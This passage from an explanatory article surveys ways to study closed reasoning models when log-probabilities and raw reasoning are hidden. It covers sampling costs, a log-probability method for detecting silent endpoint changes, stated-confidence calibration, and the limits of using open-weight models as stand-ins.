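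OpenAI has been more open about why it hides reasoning. Its *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives safety as the reason for showing only summaries of o3's and o4-mini's reasoning. When the company released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it also cited competitive advantage. The developer Simon Willison took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want competitors to train their models on o1's reasoning. He objected in *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models* that hiding how a model had handled a complex prompt was "a big step backwards" for people who build on it.

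OpenAI lets people read the raw reasoning of gpt-oss, its open-weight model. It writes in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* that its hosted models won't offer this "for the time being". Safety therefore can't be a reason to hide all raw reasoning. Competition may explain the difference better, since OpenAI has less to lose if others copy a model it has already given away.

### Counting answers instead

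Without probabilities, the researcher has to sample repeatedly and count how often each output appears. By the calculation at the start, measuring a probability of 5% to within about one percentage point takes 475 runs. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. A run that uses 1,000 tokens, including hidden reasoning, costs 5 cents, so the 475 runs cost about $24. Measuring a probability of 0.000013 with the same relative precision takes 1.9 million runs, or about $95,000. Batch processing halves these prices, but runs on hard problems can cost much more, because OpenAI notes that a model may use tens of thousands of reasoning tokens on them.

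Researchers studying a reasoning model's final answer would need to sample many answers and count them anyway. They mainly lose the ability to glance at the token probabilities of a finished text to see where to start.

Sampling settings also affect the counts. GPT-6 Astra accepts neither a temperature nor a top-p value, the cutoff that excludes the least likely tokens from sampling. One developer in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* wrote that earlier GPT-5 models accepted only a top-p of 0.98. At that setting, a token with a probability of 1% might never appear, no matter how many times the researcher ran the model. Anthropic adds a watermark to text from several Claude models. Some watermarking methods influence which tokens are drawn, and if Anthropic's does, it could distort the counts.

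The model may also change while the researcher is collecting samples. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to notice this, which itself depends on log-probabilities. They send the letter "x" every hour, request one token of output, and compare the average log-probability of each candidate token before and after a given time:

S = (1 ÷ n) × Σ over n tokens of | mean logprob before − mean logprob after |

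Averaging is necessary because log-probabilities vary even between identical requests. Other users' requests processed at the same time can affect them, as can differences in hardware. A researcher who sees a small change after an edit should therefore repeat the unedited request before attributing the change to the edit.

The method detected changes in 290 altered versions of five open models better than two alternatives that use only the model's text output, and it cost about a thousandth as much.

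| Method | AUC for detecting a change | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of longer replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The researchers then monitored 189 real endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, a little less than one per endpoint per year, but could not confirm them. Two of the providers they contacted declined to give details, though one of the two said it makes changes regularly. Of the suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, so researchers who need a fixed model should run their own copy rather than rely on a hosted one.

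### Asking for confidence

Another substitute is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which works on any closed model and takes one run. Hsiao tested 18 models on grading tasks and found that the wording of the request matters a great deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 checked whether texts were faithful to their sources, adding a warning against overconfidence and a request to reason before deciding reduced its calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Newer models kept their accuracy when given the warning and an instruction to argue both sides, but models from before 2025 became less accurate.

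Stated confidence has a more basic problem as a tool for investigating an odd answer, because it estimates whether the answer is right, not how often the model would give it. A model could be 95% confident in an answer that it gives in only half of its runs. A single number also doesn't show which other words were likely at each point. Asking for confidence also changes the prompt, which may change the answer.

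### Studying an open model instead

An open-weight model provides all the access that closed models lack, including access to activations, but it is a different model. *NDIF* (National Deep Inference Fabric) surveys 184 recent interpretability studies and reports a 40% gap on MMLU between commonly analysed models and frontier systems. The paper doesn't specify whether this means percentage points or a relative difference, but it makes little practical difference. If a frontier system scored 90%, the commonly analysed models would score about 50% or 54% respectively, on a test where guessing gives 25%.

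Findings from open models may not carry over to closed ones. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations left its Spanish writing intact, but the same kind of swap in small open models changed the language of the text. This is more direct evidence than a gap in test scores, which doesn't prove that the models compute their answers differently. Removing a direction corrected most of the wrong signs in Llama-3.3-70B but hardly any in Phi-4, so even two open models can differ. Remote services such as NDIF's reduce the problem, but they offer large open models rather than the closed ones most people use.

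A result from an open model can still suggest a prediction to test on a closed one. Suppose a researcher finds that an open model's answer depends on a professor's opinion mentioned in the prompt, and traces the effect to certain attention heads. The researcher can then run the closed model a few hundred times with the opinion and a few hundred times without it. If its answers shift in the same way, the opinion influences both models. Only the closed model's developer can check whether it uses similar heads.
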